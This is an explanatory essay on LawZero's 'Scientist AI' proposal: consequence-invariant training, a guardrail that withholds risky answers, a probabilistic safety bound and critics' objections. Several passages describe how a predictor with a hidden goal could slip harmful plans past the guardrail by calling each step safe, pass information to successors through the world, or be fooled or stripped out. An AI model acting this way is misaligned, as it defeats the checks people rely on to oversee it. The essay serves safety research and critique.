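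#### Training that ignores consequences

A forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and savers trust the Predictor completely.

| Forecast of failure | What savers do | Actual chance of failure | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Leave their money in | 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | Withdraw some of it | 80% | 1.00 |
| 99% | Withdraw nearly all of it | 99% | 0.08 |

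The forecasts of 10% and 99% are both self-fulfilling, so both are perfectly calibrated. But the 99% forecast has a much lower loss because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. If developers rewarded a predictor for how accurately it predicted what happened after each forecast, training would favor the 99% forecast, which ruins the bank.

Consequence invariance rules this out. The training objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the network may depend only on how well the Predictor explains a fixed set of past records, not on what its answers cause. A record of a bank that failed in 1931 gives the same loss whatever the Predictor's forecasts would do to banks today, so training does not reward a preference for 99%.

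The Predictor still has to understand that forecasts have effects. It therefore learns to answer questions of the form "if the system released forecast q, how likely would the bank be to fail?" For q = 10% the answer is 10%, and for q = 99% it is 99%. Each question has one right answer. A forecast is consistent with its own effects if

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where Q is the Predictor's answer and "do" means that the system actually releases the forecast, as opposed to merely observing one.

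Consequence invariance doesn't determine which consistent forecast to release. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the scaffold, which must use written criteria that people can inspect, such as the lowest risk of harm. Here, that criterion selects the 10% forecast. Some questions have no consistent forecast. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is above 50%, and take it otherwise, any precise forecast may make itself wrong. The scaffold then has to release a forecast with the smallest possible error.

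Retraining leaves another gap, because the rules let later versions learn from records of what happened after earlier forecasts, as long as the dataset is fixed during each training run. One critic worries that a predictor could in effect send information to its successors by influencing the world. No single run would reward it for doing so, but a company that kept whichever version performed best in use would reintroduce that reward. The rules forbid selecting models this way, although it is normal business practice.

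Bengio and colleagues also formally define consequence invariance, by relabeling future events in ways that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabeled copy alike. In their example, a counter moves left or right along a number line, and the forecasts affect its odds. Swapping left and right changes nothing important, so a predictor with this symmetry can't steer the counter to +10 from every position, because any pull towards +10 comes with an equal pull towards −10. It could still steer the counter back to 0, which is its own mirror image. In the bank example, the protection comes from the fixed dataset. The symmetry doesn't protect the bank directly, because failure and survival aren't equally likely to begin with.

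#### Withholding answers

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if it releases the answer and how likely it is if it stays silent. It compares the two in log-odds:

increase in risk = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of harm after release and p₀ is the probability after silence. If the harm is a bank failure, a forecast of 99% raises the log-odds by 4.60 + 2.20 = 6.80, while a forecast of 10% doesn't raise them. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail blocks the first forecast and allows the second.

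LawZero describes a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that telling the user this would cause harm, so the user receives no estimate.

The rule assumes that silence is safe, so it could suppress a justified warning that a bank is secretly insolvent if the warning would make the bank's collapse more likely. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is also risky need a separate analysis.

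### The safety bound and its assumptions

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor with a hidden goal could let a harmful plan through by calling each step safe. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a limit the designers have set. Their theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

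P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

Randomly initialized networks can be sorted into groups with nearly the same loss. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies a group's share of them. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a billion.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the strength of the result depends on its assumptions:

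- Serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes, so dangerous predictors are very rare at every level of loss.
- Training doesn't concentrate on the dangerous ones. Consequence invariance supports this because nothing in the training signal points towards them.
- The prior and the dataset are neutral, meaning that nobody has chosen them to steer the outcome.
- The ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail.

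Bengio and colleagues illustrate the first assumption with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 messages in all. If it had a 1 in 100 chance of misjudging each message, independently of the others, the chance of misjudging all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

They say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the chance could be much larger. A network uses the same parameters for every message, so one blind spot can cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1 in 1,000 networks at some level of loss underestimates slow psychological harm, R is at least 0.001.

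Nobody can measure R or C directly. Almost no random network predicts well, so researchers can't estimate R at low losses just by generating random networks and counting the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

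### Whether accuracy and safety go together

A predictor can help a harmful plan past the guardrail only by answering "safe" many times when the posterior indicates "dangerous". Training penalizes each of these differences, so the more accurate the predictor becomes, the less it can deceive anyone. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety.

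This is an attractive feature of the design because greater capability usually makes a hidden goal more dangerous. The argument is sound in the limit, since a predictor that exactly matches a safe posterior cannot be deceptive.

Before that limit, the average loss can be low even when the few answers that a harmful plan needs are wrong, just as it was low despite the wrong bit in long copied strings. If questions about harm receive 1% of the weight in training, badly wrong answers to 1 in 10,000 of them, each adding 10 bits of loss, raise the average loss by only 0.00001 bits. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions substantial weight, which helps, but someone still has to choose questions that cover the dangerous cases.

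The argument also covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor, not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. A more accurate predictor is more useful to someone with bad intentions.

### What LawZero has built and tested

The July 2026 paper is theoretical. It specifies what the program that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm or test a trained Predictor. Bengio told the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that an early, "scrappy" version was still being planned.

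LawZero can build a prototype by training small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch. It can also fine-tune an existing language model with the new objective and the relabeled data, and measure whether the model becomes more honest without becoming less capable. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, so success with fine-tuning would be evidence for the method but not for the theorem.

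The immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

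### Objections and replies

Critics of an earlier version of Scientist AI, from 2025, objected that it would predict as though its predictions had no effect. People would use those predictions to make decisions, so the Predictor would be describing a world slightly different from the real one. The newer design largely resolves this in principle by including released forecasts among the causes it models. In practice the problem remains, because the Predictor needs accurate answers about forecasts that nobody has released. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem.

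A related objection is that a system can't learn causes by watching. If people who take a medicine tend to recover, the medicine may work, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. An experiment can separate these explanations, but a predictor that never acts can't run one. Bengio replies that the Predictor can learn from records of other people's experiments and other agents' actions. It could also estimate which new experiment would be most informative, and people or a separate program could then run that experiment.

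That reply works well for much of science, where records of experiments are plentiful, but it is less convincing for skills that nobody has recorded yet. AlphaZero became better than any person because it could learn from games it played itself, and a Scientist AI limited to existing records might fall behind agents that can practice. Bengio proposes adding new records and retraining continually, which is safe only if developers follow the rules on feedback.

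A guardrail that is much less capable than the agent it monitors may be easy to fool. Bengio thinks a guardrail needs less computation than a general agent because it only has to predict harm, and that it can reject proposals when it is unsure. But he says that no imperfect guardrail can withstand an agent trained specifically to defeat it.

The Explainer's statements are in ordinary language, so people can check them. Bengio and colleagues expect a hidden agent to show up either in those statements or as a pattern of bad predictions. They admit that this solves only part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a network may hold beliefs that never appear in its statements. Better predictors can do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so this gap matters more as the Predictor improves.

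Critics' main practical objection to Scientist AI is that it may arrive too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy by April 2026, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio that month. A frontier-scale model would cost billions. Companies also want agents, and competition discourages them from trying an unfamiliar method. Bengio replies that Scientist AI can use the same network designs, raw data and optimization methods as current models. He hopes a small demonstration will persuade companies or governments to pay for a large one. Even an unfinished alternative would be valuable if the companies' current methods fail, but that doesn't make Scientist AI likely to be ready in time.

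### The predictor inside an agent

Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and "affordances", the actions available to a system. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. But intelligence is the hard part to build, and a short scaffold can add goals and affordances. The scaffold would query the Predictor for how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal and how likely it is to cause harm, discard the risky actions and carry out the most promising one left.

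Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system can be an agent even if the Predictor isn't, and that their guarantee doesn't cover such agents. Bengio treats this partly as an advantage, because the goal is then written in code people can read, rather than hidden in a network's parameters. This improves on an agent whose goals nobody can inspect. But anyone who controls the program can delete the third step, and Bengio acknowledges that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the system to "fend for yourself".

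Searching for the best action also makes ordinary mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the Predictor is honest but greatly overrates 1 action in 1,000. A program that compares 10,000 actions will find about 10 overrated ones, and one of them will probably get the highest score. If the guardrail makes similar mistakes, it may approve that action.

As a remedy, Bengio proposes training the part that chooses actions together with the guardrail, so that it avoids actions whose risks the guardrail can't judge reliably. He told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics can give agents the same kind of guarantee. The July paper leaves this to future work, so the published argument doesn't yet cover agents, the systems companies most want to build.

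How well Scientist AI meets the standards for differential safety depends on how people use it. Using it as a guardrail for agents that companies already run would come closest to the strictest standard, which allows no gain in capability. The guardrail would block some actions without making the agents better at anything, as long as nobody could use the Predictor separately. Even so, a company with a guardrail might release an agent it would otherwise have kept back.

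Scientist AI would fail the strictest standard because it is a general-purpose predictor that Bengio expects to match current models and perhaps reason better than they do. Counting just agentic capability would help only if nobody could build an agent around the Predictor, which is hard to guarantee when the scaffold is so short. Scientist AI could still meet the second standard, a better ratio of safety to capability than ordinary progress provides, if it replaced models of similar ability that were more likely to have hidden goals. To show this, LawZero would need to train both kinds of model at the same scale and compare them.

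It is harder to say whether it would reduce the total risk. Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. A capable predictor that honestly answers its owner's questions could reduce the risk of losing control while increasing the risk that its owner uses it to seize power.
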